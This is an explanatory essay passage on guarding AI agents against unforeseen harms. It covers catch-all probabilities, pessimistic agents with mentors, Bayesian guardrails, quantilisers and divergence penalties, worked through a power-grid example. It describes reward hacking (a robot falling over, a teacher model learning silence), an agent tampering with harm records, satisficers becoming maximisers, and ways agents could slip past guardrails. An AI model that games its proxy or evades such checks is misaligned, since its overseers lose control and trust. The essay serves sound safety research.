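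BSI Economics' *Why should economists pay attention to extreme climate change scenarios?* treats Weitzman's theorem as an argument for a general *precautionary principle*. A modest version holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying affordable protection against serious harm. A stronger version forbids any action that might cause such harm until someone shows that it is safe. Much of the dispute is about the burden of proof. Weitzman wants anyone who ignores the bad tail to explain why it doesn't matter, while Nordhaus thinks the theorem's assumptions are too special to shift the burden so broadly.

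The strong version has the same flaw as an absolute ban on risking a death, because it forbids every option when inaction is dangerous too, as when old equipment might cause a cascade whether or not someone retunes it. The modest version still leaves the company to decide how much it will give up for a precaution. Choosing small retuning over loosened protection loses 17.5 units of expected utility a month if the true probability of a cascade is 1%, but gains about 64 if it is 5%. A company that can't tell which probability is right could reasonably accept the possible 17.5-unit loss as protection against the larger one, and it could commit in advance to changing the plan if specific warning signs appear.

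## Can an agent guard against possibilities it has never considered?

Worst-case rules and risk-averse rules both leave an agent exposed to dangers that aren't on its list of worlds. *Bayes' rule*, the standard way for an agent to learn from experience, doesn't fix this. The agent multiplies the probability of each world by how likely its latest observation was in that world, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. A world that starts at zero therefore stays at zero whatever the agent observes, and a world missing from the model has no probability to update.

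Suppose the grid's sensors show neighbouring pieces of equipment starting to overload. The table gives invented chances of these readings in each world, and the resulting probabilities for an agent whose model includes a cascade and for one whose model doesn't.

| World | Chance of the readings | Cascade modelled: before | After | Cascade missing: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.01% | 97% | 1% | 98% | 33% |
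| Hidden fault | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 67% |
| Cascade | 90% | 1% | 97% | – | – |

The agent whose model lacks the cascade becomes fairly confident of a hidden fault, the closest explanation it has, and more readings of the same kind would make it more confident. Its model as a whole gave the readings a probability of only 0.03%, compared with 0.9% for the model that includes the cascade, which is a clue that something is wrong. But Bayes' rule only compares the worlds in the model with one another, so the agent's update doesn't reflect how poorly they all predicted the readings. A low probability also doesn't prove that the model is missing something, since any sufficiently detailed record is improbable.

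### Leaving room for "something else"

The agent can correct this only by adding the missing world, which Steele and Stefánsson call awareness growth. In one of their examples, someone deciding whether to rent or buy a flat has considered only whether the landlord will raise the rent. They might then realise that the landlord could sell, which adds a new possibility, or that interest rates could rise, which divides the existing possibilities more finely. People can't predict which possibility they will become aware of next, but they can often tell when they have probably missed something, for example when they deploy a new technology.

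An agent that suspects its model is incomplete could reserve some probability for a *catch-all*, a possibility labelled "something else". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this can cover every possibility the agent hasn't thought of, because the agent would need some grasp of all the possibilities to know which were left over. They accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for a broad class of events that the agent thinks it may later be able to describe. People reason this way when they decide whether to cycle to work and allow for "some unusual road incident" without listing specific ones, such as a collision or a swooping magpie.

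The main example is solar geoengineering, which could cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might favour it in every scenario described so far and still reject it, because the scenarios nobody has described seem too dangerous. This is consistent with maximising expected utility, as long as the policymaker assigns a probability and a utility to "something else", meaning any scenario not yet described.

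Suppose the grid agent has no cascade in its model but gives "something else" a probability of 1%, with the routine world at 97%. This catch-all can change the agent's choice only if it expects an unknown event to be worse under some plans than others. Otherwise, its ranking of the plans stays the same and it still loosens protection. For example, if it expects an unknown event to cause no loss under large retuning, it rejects loosened protection only if it expects a loss of more than 2,325 under that plan. If the probability is 0.1%, the threshold rises to about 23,500. The agent has no direct evidence about either the probability or the loss.

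Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, show how an observer could infer such numbers from an agent's choices. They add "none of the above" to the list of an action's possible consequences. In their example, a patient chooses between two medicines, each of which can succeed or fail. Adding the unknown consequence gives each medicine three possible results, so there are nine states of the world instead of four. They prove that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, it acts as if it had a probability for every state and a utility for the unknown consequence. That utility is high if the unknown excites the agent and low if it frightens the agent.

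Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. An old medicine works 70% of the time and has no undiscovered effects. A new one works 80% of the time, fails 15% of the time and has an unknown effect 5% of the time. If the unknown effect is worth *u*, the new medicine has an expected value of 0.80 + 0.05*u*, compared with 0.70 for the old one, so the agent prefers the new medicine only if *u* is above −2.

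An agent that is recklessly excited by the unknown can satisfy every axiom, so a designer can't use the axioms to decide what probability or utility to give an unknown consequence. That consequence has the same utility whichever action leads to it. The agent can therefore treat loosened protection as more likely than a small retuning to cause a surprise, but it can't expect the surprise to be a worse one. Karni and Vierø allow the agent's sense of its own ignorance to change as it learns. It can shrink, as when explorers found new regions and left less of the Earth to discover, or grow, as when the discovery of atoms gave scientists reason to think they knew less than they had believed.

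Many philosophers doubt that evidence can settle how probable "something else" is, because nobody can say how well the evidence fits a hypothesis with no content. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) replies that people can know useful things about a possibility they can't describe. For example, someone expecting a book from a friend who loves experimental writing has good reason to think it will be neither a novel nor a poetry collection. Similarly, physicists who know how many past theories failed may reasonably expect the correct theory to be one that nobody has formulated.

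De Canson also argues that orthodox Bayesianism requires a catch-all. An agent that assigns a probability to "a novel or poems" must also assign one to its negation, "something else". When the agent later learns about short stories, it splits "something else" into "short stories" and "something else still", and leaves the older possibilities unchanged.

On this view, the grid agent can come to suspect something it has not identified because of its sensor readings. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability for "something else" and thinks there would be a 5% chance of getting these readings if "something else" were true. Once it sees the readings, the probability of "something else" rises to 63%. If it puts the chance of getting the readings at 0.5% instead, the probability rises only to 14%. The critics are right that this chance is hard to justify, but de Canson is also right that the same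 is true for many ordinary hypotheses.

A designer therefore has good reason to include a catch-all, and could base its probability on how often earlier changes to power grids failed in ways nobody had listed. But the designer could learn little from that frequency about which of the four plans is most at risk of another such failure.

### An agent that assumes the worst among likely worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace the single catch-all with an enormous collection of specific worlds. Each *world-model* in the collection gives the probability of every possible observation and reward, given the agent's next action and everything that has happened so far. The agent also has a *mentor*, who could be a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step, it does the following:

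1. It updates the probabilities of the world-models by Bayes' rule and ranks them from most to least probable.
2. It keeps the most probable ones, stopping as soon as their combined probability exceeds a share *β*.
3. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward in any world-model it has kept. It selects the policy for which this worst case is best, as a maxmin agent would.
4. It picks one world-model and one hypothesis about how the mentor behaves, both at random in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world.
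5. If the mentor's result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows the policy it selected.

The next table applies the first three steps to the grid, with the three worlds as the world-models.

| *β* | Worlds kept | Small retuning: worst case | Large retuning: worst case | Loosened protection: worst case | Choice |
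|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Routine | 20 | 35 | 60 | Loosen protection |
| 0.98 | Routine, hidden fault | 18 | 10 | −40 | Small retuning |
| 0.995 | All three | 10 | −200 | −2,000 | Small retuning |

At a *β* of 0.95, the routine world's 97% probability is enough to meet the threshold, so the pessimistic agent ignores both dangers. At 0.98, it also considers the hidden fault, which happens to make it reject loosening protection.

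Now suppose that nobody has thought of the cascade, and the company adds a fifth plan, postponing maintenance. This plan is worth 30 in a routine month, 25 with a hidden fault and −500 in a cascade. The agent's model contains only the routine world at 98% and the hidden fault at 2%. If *β* is 0.98 or more, the agent keeps both worlds and postpones maintenance, because the plan's worst case in the model is 25, compared with 18 for small retuning. Raising *β* further makes no difference, since the model has no more worlds to add. If the cascade were in the model at 1%, any *β* of 0.99 or more would include it, and the agent would choose small retuning.

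Postponing maintenance may be a reasonable bet. If the probability of a cascade is 1%, postponing has an expected utility of 24.6, compared with 19.9 for small retuning. Small retuning does better only if the probability is above about 1.9%. But the company built this agent to avoid the worst case, and the agent chose to postpone maintenance without knowing what the worst case was.

### How a pessimist can avoid a danger nobody has described

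Cohen and Hutter nevertheless prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause a cascade, even if nobody has told it what a cascade is. This works because the agent's collection contains far more than three worlds. For a very wide class of events, it includes a twin of the true world that is identical until the event first happens, after which the agent never receives reward again. Let *μ* be the true world, *E* an event that has never happened, and *μ<sub>E</sub>* the twin.

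1. Until *E* happens, *μ* and *μ<sub>E</sub>* make the same predictions. No evidence can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes.
2. The probability of the true world rarely falls far. The chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%.
3. If *β* is close enough to 1, the twin will therefore probably always be among the worlds the agent keeps.
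4. In the twin, any policy whose next action makes *E* happen is worth zero.
5. The agent therefore picks a policy that doesn't cause *E*. If every policy has a worst case of zero, it defers to the mentor.

If *w*(*μ<sub>E</sub>*) is the twin's starting probability, the result is

$$P(\text{the agent itself ever causes } E \text{ for the first time})\;\le\;\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Suppose the twin's initial probability is one in 100,000. To keep the chance of failure to 1%, the designer has to set *β* to 0.9999999. With *β* at 0.98, the right-hand side is 2,000, which guarantees nothing. A *β* high enough for one event may be too low for another whose twin is less probable.

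The designers don't have to describe *E*, and the mentor has to avoid causing it but doesn't have to recognise it. However, the theorem requires the true world to be in the collection. It also requires that some possible program could recognise *E* from the history and the next action within a set limit on computing time, even if nobody has written that program. The agent also needs unlimited computing power, and Cohen and Hutter have no practical way to run it except on very simple collections of worlds.

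A very pessimistic agent would also avoid harmless actions that nobody has tried. For example, it couldn't rule out that a better maintenance schedule would end all reward forever, so it would wait for the mentor to try the schedule first. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they give no limit on how long this takes.

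The theorem also makes an exception for events that the mentor causes. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails at every step by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. Cohen and Hutter prove that however high *β* is, heads will be chosen more than half the time in the long run, because the agent learns to prefer it. An observer will eventually be 99% sure that the choices are biased, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't make the choice that convinces the observer, so the mentor must usually make it. Similarly, an agent might run a grid closer and closer to its limits, through steps that each have a precedent, until an operator's ordinary action starts the cascade.

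### Upper limits on the chance of harm

An agent that is pessimistic about everything misses out on a lot of useful work. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) confines pessimism to a *guardrail*, a separate check that blocks an action if its chance of causing harm might exceed a limit. The paper compares the problem to consulting a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority could outvote that expert, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct one.

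Some theories fit the evidence much better than others, so the guardrail can ignore the least plausible ones. In one version, it ranks theories by probability and keeps a theory only if its probability is at least *α* times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If *α* is smaller than *δ* times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the guardrail always keeps the true theory, and its highest estimate is never too low.

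Suppose the chance that loosened protection causes a blackout is 0.5% under one theory, 2% under a second and 5% under a third, and the theories have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. The average estimate is 0.71%, so a guardrail that uses the average with a limit of 1% lets the agent go ahead. The cautious guardrail blocks the plan if *α* is 0.05, because it keeps the two most probable theories and uses an estimate of 2%. It also blocks the plan if *α* is 0.01, because it then keeps all three theories and uses 5%.

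When the data are independent draws from an unchanging source, a simpler guardrail eventually works. It multiplies each theory's probability by that theory's estimate of harm, then uses the estimate from the theory with the highest product. In the example, that estimate is only 0.5%. If the 5% theory is true, the estimate will be too low until enough evidence arrives, and the proof doesn't show how much is needed.

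Both guarantees require the true theory to have some probability from the start. Bengio and colleagues note that if it is missing and the data are independent, the probability shifts to whichever theories come closest to the true distribution of the data. A theory can come very close and still be badly wrong about a rare blackout.

The agent might also tamper with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, the theory that harm is whatever they show makes the same predictions as the theory that harm is what really happened. So, as with the twin worlds, no evidence distinguishes the two theories before the first act of tampering. A guardrail that keeps both theories can treat that first act as harmful.

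Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. The agent had up to 25 turns, and its 1,024 theories of the payouts always included the correct one. With a small *α*, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With an *α* close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. With values in between, the results were closer to those of a guardrail that averaged the theories. The agent sometimes earned less and died more often than it did with the averaging guardrail, and sometimes the opposite.

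The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious method to a plain average, and it did not test what happens when the true theory is missing. Like other limits on single actions, the method also lets risk accumulate over time. If the chance of an explosion is 10% per turn, the chance of at least one in 25 turns is about 93%.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a realistic set of theories, so a working guardrail would probably rely on a neural network to estimate them. That network might have flaws that an agent could exploit, or it might develop goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a way to train a network without giving it a reason to mislead anyone.

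Their predictor estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed set of data. Most of the data record only that somebody made a claim, such as "the operator reported that the grid was stable", and the predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. Its developers never reward it for what happens after they use its predictions. The design is theoretical, and its developers have not yet specified an algorithm for labelling the data.

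The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability *p* of a specified harm both if the system releases an answer and if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by at least a set amount. For example, raising the probability of a regional blackout from 0.1% to 1% increases the log-odds by about 2.3, and so does raising it from one in a million to one in 100,000. The guardrail therefore limits how much an answer multiplies the risk but doesn't cap the risk itself.

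Small increases can add up here as well. If fifty answers each raise the log-odds by 0.1 and their effects add, the risk rises from 0.001% to about 0.15%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that designers would have to check the total separately. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, which may not be true if an operator needs advice in an emergency.

The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the risk of harm too much even with the guardrail in place. This chance is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of error before training, times the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

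Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each mistake independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer this only as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence and nobody can compute either number in practice. Independence is an especially poor assumption when the predictor has overlooked something, because a predictor that never considers cascades, for example, will make the same mistake on every question where they matter.

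The theorem's standard for a predictor is also the ideal Bayesian answer given the data, not the truth. A predictor that ignores cascades therefore counts as safe if the data would give even an ideal reasoner no reason to worry about one. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the data are adequate as a separate question that their theorems don't settle.

They do assume that a correct model is among the candidates. This assumption is much more plausible than for the grid agent's table of worlds, because their candidates can use words, mathematics and computer code of any length, and a cascade is easy to describe in words. But a real system can consider only a tiny fraction of what it could describe. For hard questions, the predictor can use a second network that suggests a few relevant statements, and a danger that this network never suggests might be overlooked. Developers could measure part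 of this risk by removing every mention of a known type of failure from the training data and checking whether the system still suggests it.

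## How hard should an agent optimise?

An agent can also guard against dangers nobody has listed by optimising its proxy less hard, which researchers call *mild* or *soft* optimisation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) motivates this with the intuition that finding a way to exploit a reward usually takes more optimisation than finding the behaviour the designer wanted.

### Why "good enough" is not enough

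The obvious way to build a mild agent is to make it *satisfice*, or accept any plan that meets some threshold. *Soft optimizer*, an article on the Alignment Forum, explains why such an agent could still choose an extreme plan. Suppose an AI gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the AI prefers a 99.99% chance of success to a 99.9% chance, so it may still go to extremes to make sure. If it instead accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, it no longer has a reason to go to extremes, but it could still choose an extreme plan because those also pass the threshold.

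The grid agent has the same problem. If it accepts any plan that scores at least 15 in a routine month, then small retuning, large retuning and loosened protection all qualify, and the rule gives it no reason to avoid loosening protection.

A satisficer may even have a reason to turn itself into a maximiser. In an example from a comment on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a game show contestant wants to win at least 9 paperclips on average. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes through to a final, where the host offers her 9 and, if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9 and average 8.5, which is below her target. If she makes herself a maximiser before the toss, she will hold out for 10 and average 9. Other commenters reply that an agent has no need to rewrite itself if it can commit to a whole strategy in advance, or if it already meets its target.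 These replies seem right, so the title's "want" is too strong. But building a maximiser is often an easy way to meet a target, and a satisficer has no objection to doing so.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that satisficers share another tendency with maximisers, which is to choose actions that keep more outcomes within reach, whatever their goal. Suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and an agent picks at random among those worth at least 3. Averaged over the six possible orders, it picks from any given pair of outcomes two thirds of the time and picks the remaining outcome one third of the time.

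### Picking at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise kind of mild agent, called a *quantiliser*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The agent starts from a base policy, such as how often human engineers would choose each plan. It ranks the plans by proxy score, keeps the top share *q* of the base policy, and picks from that share at random. With *q* = 1 it imitates the engineers, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the plans they might choose.

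The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base policy. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the main step of the proof. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that the base policy chooses plan *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantiliser does.

1. The agent discards every plan outside the top share, and divides the probabilities of the rest by *q* so that they add up to 1. If the cut-off falls within a plan, it keeps only part of that plan's probability. So *Q*(*a*) is never more than *D*(*a*)/*q*.
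2. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that plan *a* does, by any measure that is never negative.
3. Multiplying both sides of the inequality in step 1 by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all plans gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The proof doesn't use the agent's model of the world or require anyone to specify the harm. The bound therefore covers even a cascade that neither the agent nor its designers have thought of.

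Suppose the grid engineers leave the settings alone 50% of the time, retune a little 40% of the time, retune a lot 9.9% of the time and loosen the protection 0.1% of the time. The agent ranks the plans by the routine column. The last two columns give expected true utility if the probability of a cascade is 1% or 10% and the probability of the hidden fault is 2%.

| Who chooses | Loosens protection | Proxy score | Expected loss in a cascade | True utility, 1% cascade | True utility, 10% cascade |
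|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 0.1% | 11.5 | 21.8 | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| Quantiliser, *q* = 0.5 | 0.2% | 23.1 | 43.6 | 22.3 | 17.1 |
| Quantiliser, *q* = 0.1 | 1% | 35.3 | 218 | 32.2 | 9.4 |
| Quantiliser, *q* = 0.01 | 10% | 37.5 | 380 | 32.7 | −4.9 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 60 | 2,000 | 37.4 | −148 |

At *q* = 0.1, for example, the top tenth of the base policy consists of all the large retuning and all the loosening. The agent chooses large retuning 99% of the time and loosens the protection 1% of the time, so its expected loss in a cascade is 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 218. This is ten times the engineers' loss, the most that the bound allows. The agent's proxy score is three times theirs.

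The random choice matters because an agent that always picked one plan from the top tenth might pick the one that contains all the hidden harm. If all the engineers' expected loss came from a plan they choose one time in a thousand, always choosing that plan would multiply the expected loss by a thousand. Taylor proved that the quantiliser gets the highest proxy score possible for an agent that never chooses a plan more than 1/*q* times as often as the base policy does. It does this by giving the best-scoring plans as much probability as that limit allows.

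The bound also depends on harm never being negative. Small retuning gains 10 in a cascade, so if gains can cancel losses, the engineers' net loss is 17.8. The quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 never chooses small retuning, so its net loss is 218, about twelve times as much. Carey extends the bound to cover hidden gains of limited size, and the extended bound here is a loss of 268. If hidden gains have no limit but hidden losses do, either plain imitation or plain maximisation gives a better guarantee than quantilising. If neither has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee.

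### Choosing *q* and the base policy

*When to use quantilization* explains that an agent should imitate the base policy if the proxy score hardly differs between plans, because it can gain little by moving away from it. A quantiliser is most useful when some fairly common plans score much better than the rest. In the grid example, moving from *q* = 0.1 to 0.01 gains half a unit of true utility if the probability of a cascade is 1%, but loses about 14 if it is 10%. The move is therefore only worth making if the company is very sure of the lower figure. The choice between 0.5 and 0.1 is much closer, and it depends on the probability of a cascade, which the company doesn't know.

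*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that it is tempting to keep lowering *q*, because the agent looks better even as the risk grows, until it fails, possibly suddenly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilisation to agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong, and leaves open how an agent might adjust its own threshold as it learns.

The base policy matters even more than *q*. If the engineers had never thought of a cascade either, they might loosen the protection in a tenth of all months. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 would then loosen it every month. The bound would still hold, because the engineers' own expected loss would be at least 200, but it would permit a tenfold increase in a dangerous practice. Quantilising protects against plans that people rarely choose, so it helps with unknown dangers only if people have some reason to avoid the dangerous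 plans, even one they can't explain.

The base policy also affects whether a quantiliser would build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI notes that it probably wouldn't if such delegation would be bizarre under the base policy. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its own way of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points seem right. A grid operator would rarely hand control of the grid to a new AI system, but a software engineer routinely writes optimising programs.

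Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. Suppose equipment fails only when the protection has been loose for three months in a row. If the engineers decide afresh each month, the chance of this in any given three months is one in a billion. An agent that quantilises each month separately with *q* = 0.1 raises the chance to one in a million, a thousandfold increase. Over *n* separate choices, the chance can grow by a factor of up to 1/*q*<sup>*n*</sup>. The agent could keep the limit at 1/*q* by quantilising over plans for the whole year, but with four options a month there are about 17 million such plans. For long sequences of decisions, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially.

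Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies, using human demonstrations as the base policy. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a maximiser learned to fall over. In another, a pinball player could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilisers beat the maximisers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task at *q* = 0.01. On the other two they did somewhat worse. These results don't follow the theory closely, since it gave a guarantee only for pinball, where quantilisers did worse than imitation. A lack of data may be one reason, as the top tenth of the 380 recorded pinball games left only 38 to learn from.

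*Explained simply quantilizers* points out that a developer can get something similar by drawing *n* answers from a trusted language model and keeping the one that scores best. An answer can be kept only if it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it at least once is at most *n* times its base probability. Expected harm is therefore at most *n* times that of the base policy. On the grid, the best of ten draws scores 30.0 with an expected loss of 148 in a cascade. How to train a quantiliser, rather than filter a model's answers, is still an open problem, according to a reply in Forethought's newsletter.

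### What a KL penalty does instead

Developers of language models have mostly used a different form of restraint. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they start with a model trained to predict text, then train it to earn a high score from a reward model while penalising its KL divergence from where it started. For a single decision with proxy score *r̂*(*a*), the agent chooses the policy *P* that maximises

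$$\lambda\sum_a P(a)\,\hat r(a)\;-\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,D)$$

and the solution is

$$P(a)\;\propto\;D(a)\,e^{\lambda \hat r(a)}$$

Every plan keeps some probability, but each extra point of proxy score multiplies a plan's probability by the same factor.

With the engineers' base policy, the grid agent loosens the protection 6% of the time at *λ* = 0.1 and 55% of the time at *λ* = 0.2. It is fairer to compare a KL penalty with the quantiliser at the same divergence from the engineers' policy, which is ln 10, or about 2.3, for the quantiliser at *q* = 0.1. At that divergence, an agent with a KL penalty gets a slightly higher proxy score than the quantiliser, 39 against 35, but it loosens the protection 29% of the time instead of 1%, and its expected loss in a cascade is about 680 instead of 218. The KL divergence is an average, so an agent can make one rare plan hundreds of times more common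 as long as the rest of its behaviour stays fairly ordinary.

KL penalties can also fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, as explained earlier. But one strength is that a plan the base policy never chooses stays at zero probability.

### Staying close to an imitation

That strength disappears if the base policy is only an imitation of the people the designer trusts. Suppose the real operators never loosen the protection, but a model trained to imitate them does so with a probability of 0.1%. The operators' divergence from the imitation is only about 0.001. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the operators is infinite because it sometimes loosens the protection and they never do.

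*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem persists even for an ideal imitator. This imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, gives more initial weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, and updates by Bayes' rule.

1. Take any hypothesis about the trusted people. There is a variant that agrees with it until some event *E* happens for the first time, and afterwards pursues a near-maximal proxy score.
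2. If *E* and the proxy are simple to describe, the variant's program is only slightly longer, say by Δ bits. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times that of the original.
3. As with the twin worlds in Cohen and Hutter's proof, no amount of data changes this ratio until *E* happens.
4. When *E* happens, the imitator gives a probability of at least about 2<sup>−Δ</sup> to a sudden switch to maximising. An agent can make that switch for a total divergence of about Δ bits, however long it goes on maximising.

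The people the agent imitates might never behave like this. More training data helps very little. The simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complex as the agent sees more of the world, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues also looked for signs of this in a real language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher and earned a reward when a student, also played by Mixtral, replied in a positive tone. They capped the agent's divergence from the original model over the whole conversation at 10 or 20 nats (units of divergence calculated with natural logarithms). With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its allowed divergence early on to establish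 the silence. After that, staying silent added little divergence because the original model was likely to stay silent too. With 10 nats, the agent established this silence only some of the time. When another language model compared the conversations, it rated the original teacher above the trained one 85% of the time at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

A divergence budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the original model would do only once in 22,000 conversations. Developers who look at the average divergence per word can easily miss this, because a longer conversation lowers the average without making the agent behave any better. Cohen and colleagues found that the silences were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20.

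The experiment supports the paper's claim that an optimiser can easily steer an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It doesn't test the whole theory, as the paper acknowledges, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning a high reward. The agent also had no way to do anything catastrophic.

One proposal is to replace the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which considers several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If any model gives zero probability to operators loosening the protection, the pessimistic imitator does too. As long as the correct model is among those considered, an agent that stays close to the pessimistic imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the real people. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that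 the agent asks for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic system.

### Penalising unusual situations

Even if we have a perfect copy of the trusted policy, an agent can differ from it only slightly at each step and still reach very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this with an agent that controls insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient and has a proxy objective that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If the agent usually gives a little less insulin than the trusted policy, each dose looks similar, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

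They therefore penalise differences in the situations an agent visits as well as in the actions it takes there. They also replace the KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*, which for a base distribution *μ*<sub>0</sub> and a new one *μ* is

$$\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)=\sum_x \frac{\mu(x)^2}{\mu_0(x)}-1$$

Here *x* is a situation together with an action. Chi-squared divergence penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. An agent that always chose a plan the engineers choose once in a thousand times would have a KL divergence of 6.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 999.

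Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy has some positive correlation *r* with true reward in the situations the base policy visits. It can be badly wrong elsewhere. They call a proxy *hackable* if maximising it leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. Write Δ*R* for the agent's gain in true reward over the base policy, Δ*R̂* for its gain in proxy reward, and *σ* and *σ̂* for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

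$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \hat R}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

On the grid, with a 10% chance of a cascade, the routine column has a correlation of about 0.65 with expected true utility under the engineers' policy. But the column is hackable, because maximising it gives an expected true utility of −148. For the quantiliser with *q* = 0.5, the chi-squared divergence is 1, and the inequality guarantees a gain of at least 2.8 over the engineers' policy; the actual gain is 8.5. At *q* = 0.1, the right-hand side of the inequality is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any gain.

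Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments. In the traffic environment, the agent controls a few cars among human drivers, and its proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, it blocks the slip roads so that cars already on the motorway can go faster, while those waiting to join don't move. The table shows true reward, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
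|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

For the language model, each answer is a single decision, so penalising actions and penalising situations are equivalent. The new penalty did best in every row, though its lead was very small for the language model. On glucose control, the KL penalty prevented the disaster but did no better than the base policy.

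For these results, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength in each case using the true reward, which a real designer can't see. They report that the new penalty works over a wider range of strengths than KL, so choosing the best strength may matter less. Their theory suggests a strength of *σ̂*√(1 − *r*²), which requires knowing the correlation *r*. A grid company that had never seen a cascade would estimate *r* at nearly 1 and so set almost no penalty.

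### How much pressure is right?

Marklund and colleagues prove a result about limited optimisation that they call Goldilocks' law. The agent starts with the policy that does best when it knows nothing about its environment or what people want, choosing evenly among any policies that tie. The law applies when some of the tied policies may turn out better than others in the environment the agent actually faces. In that case, however few bits of information a designer can supply, there is some proxy within that limit and some pressure *λ* above zero for which the agent does better than at the start. Under their earlier theorem, the same agent causes a catastrophe at full pressure if the proxy contains too little information. In those conditions, a limited amount of pressure is therefore better than either none or the maximum.

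This is an existence result, so it doesn't establish whether a given proxy is one of the good ones or how to find the right pressure. The grid shows why finding the right pressure is hard. If the probability of a cascade is 10%, an agent with a KL penalty raises expected true utility from 8.5 to about 11 at *λ* = 0.05, but utility is back near 8.5 at 0.08 and has fallen to about −77 at 0.2. If the probability is 1%, the best choice is to optimise without limit. Choosing the right pressure therefore requires knowing how likely a cascade is, which is the knowledge the agent was missing.

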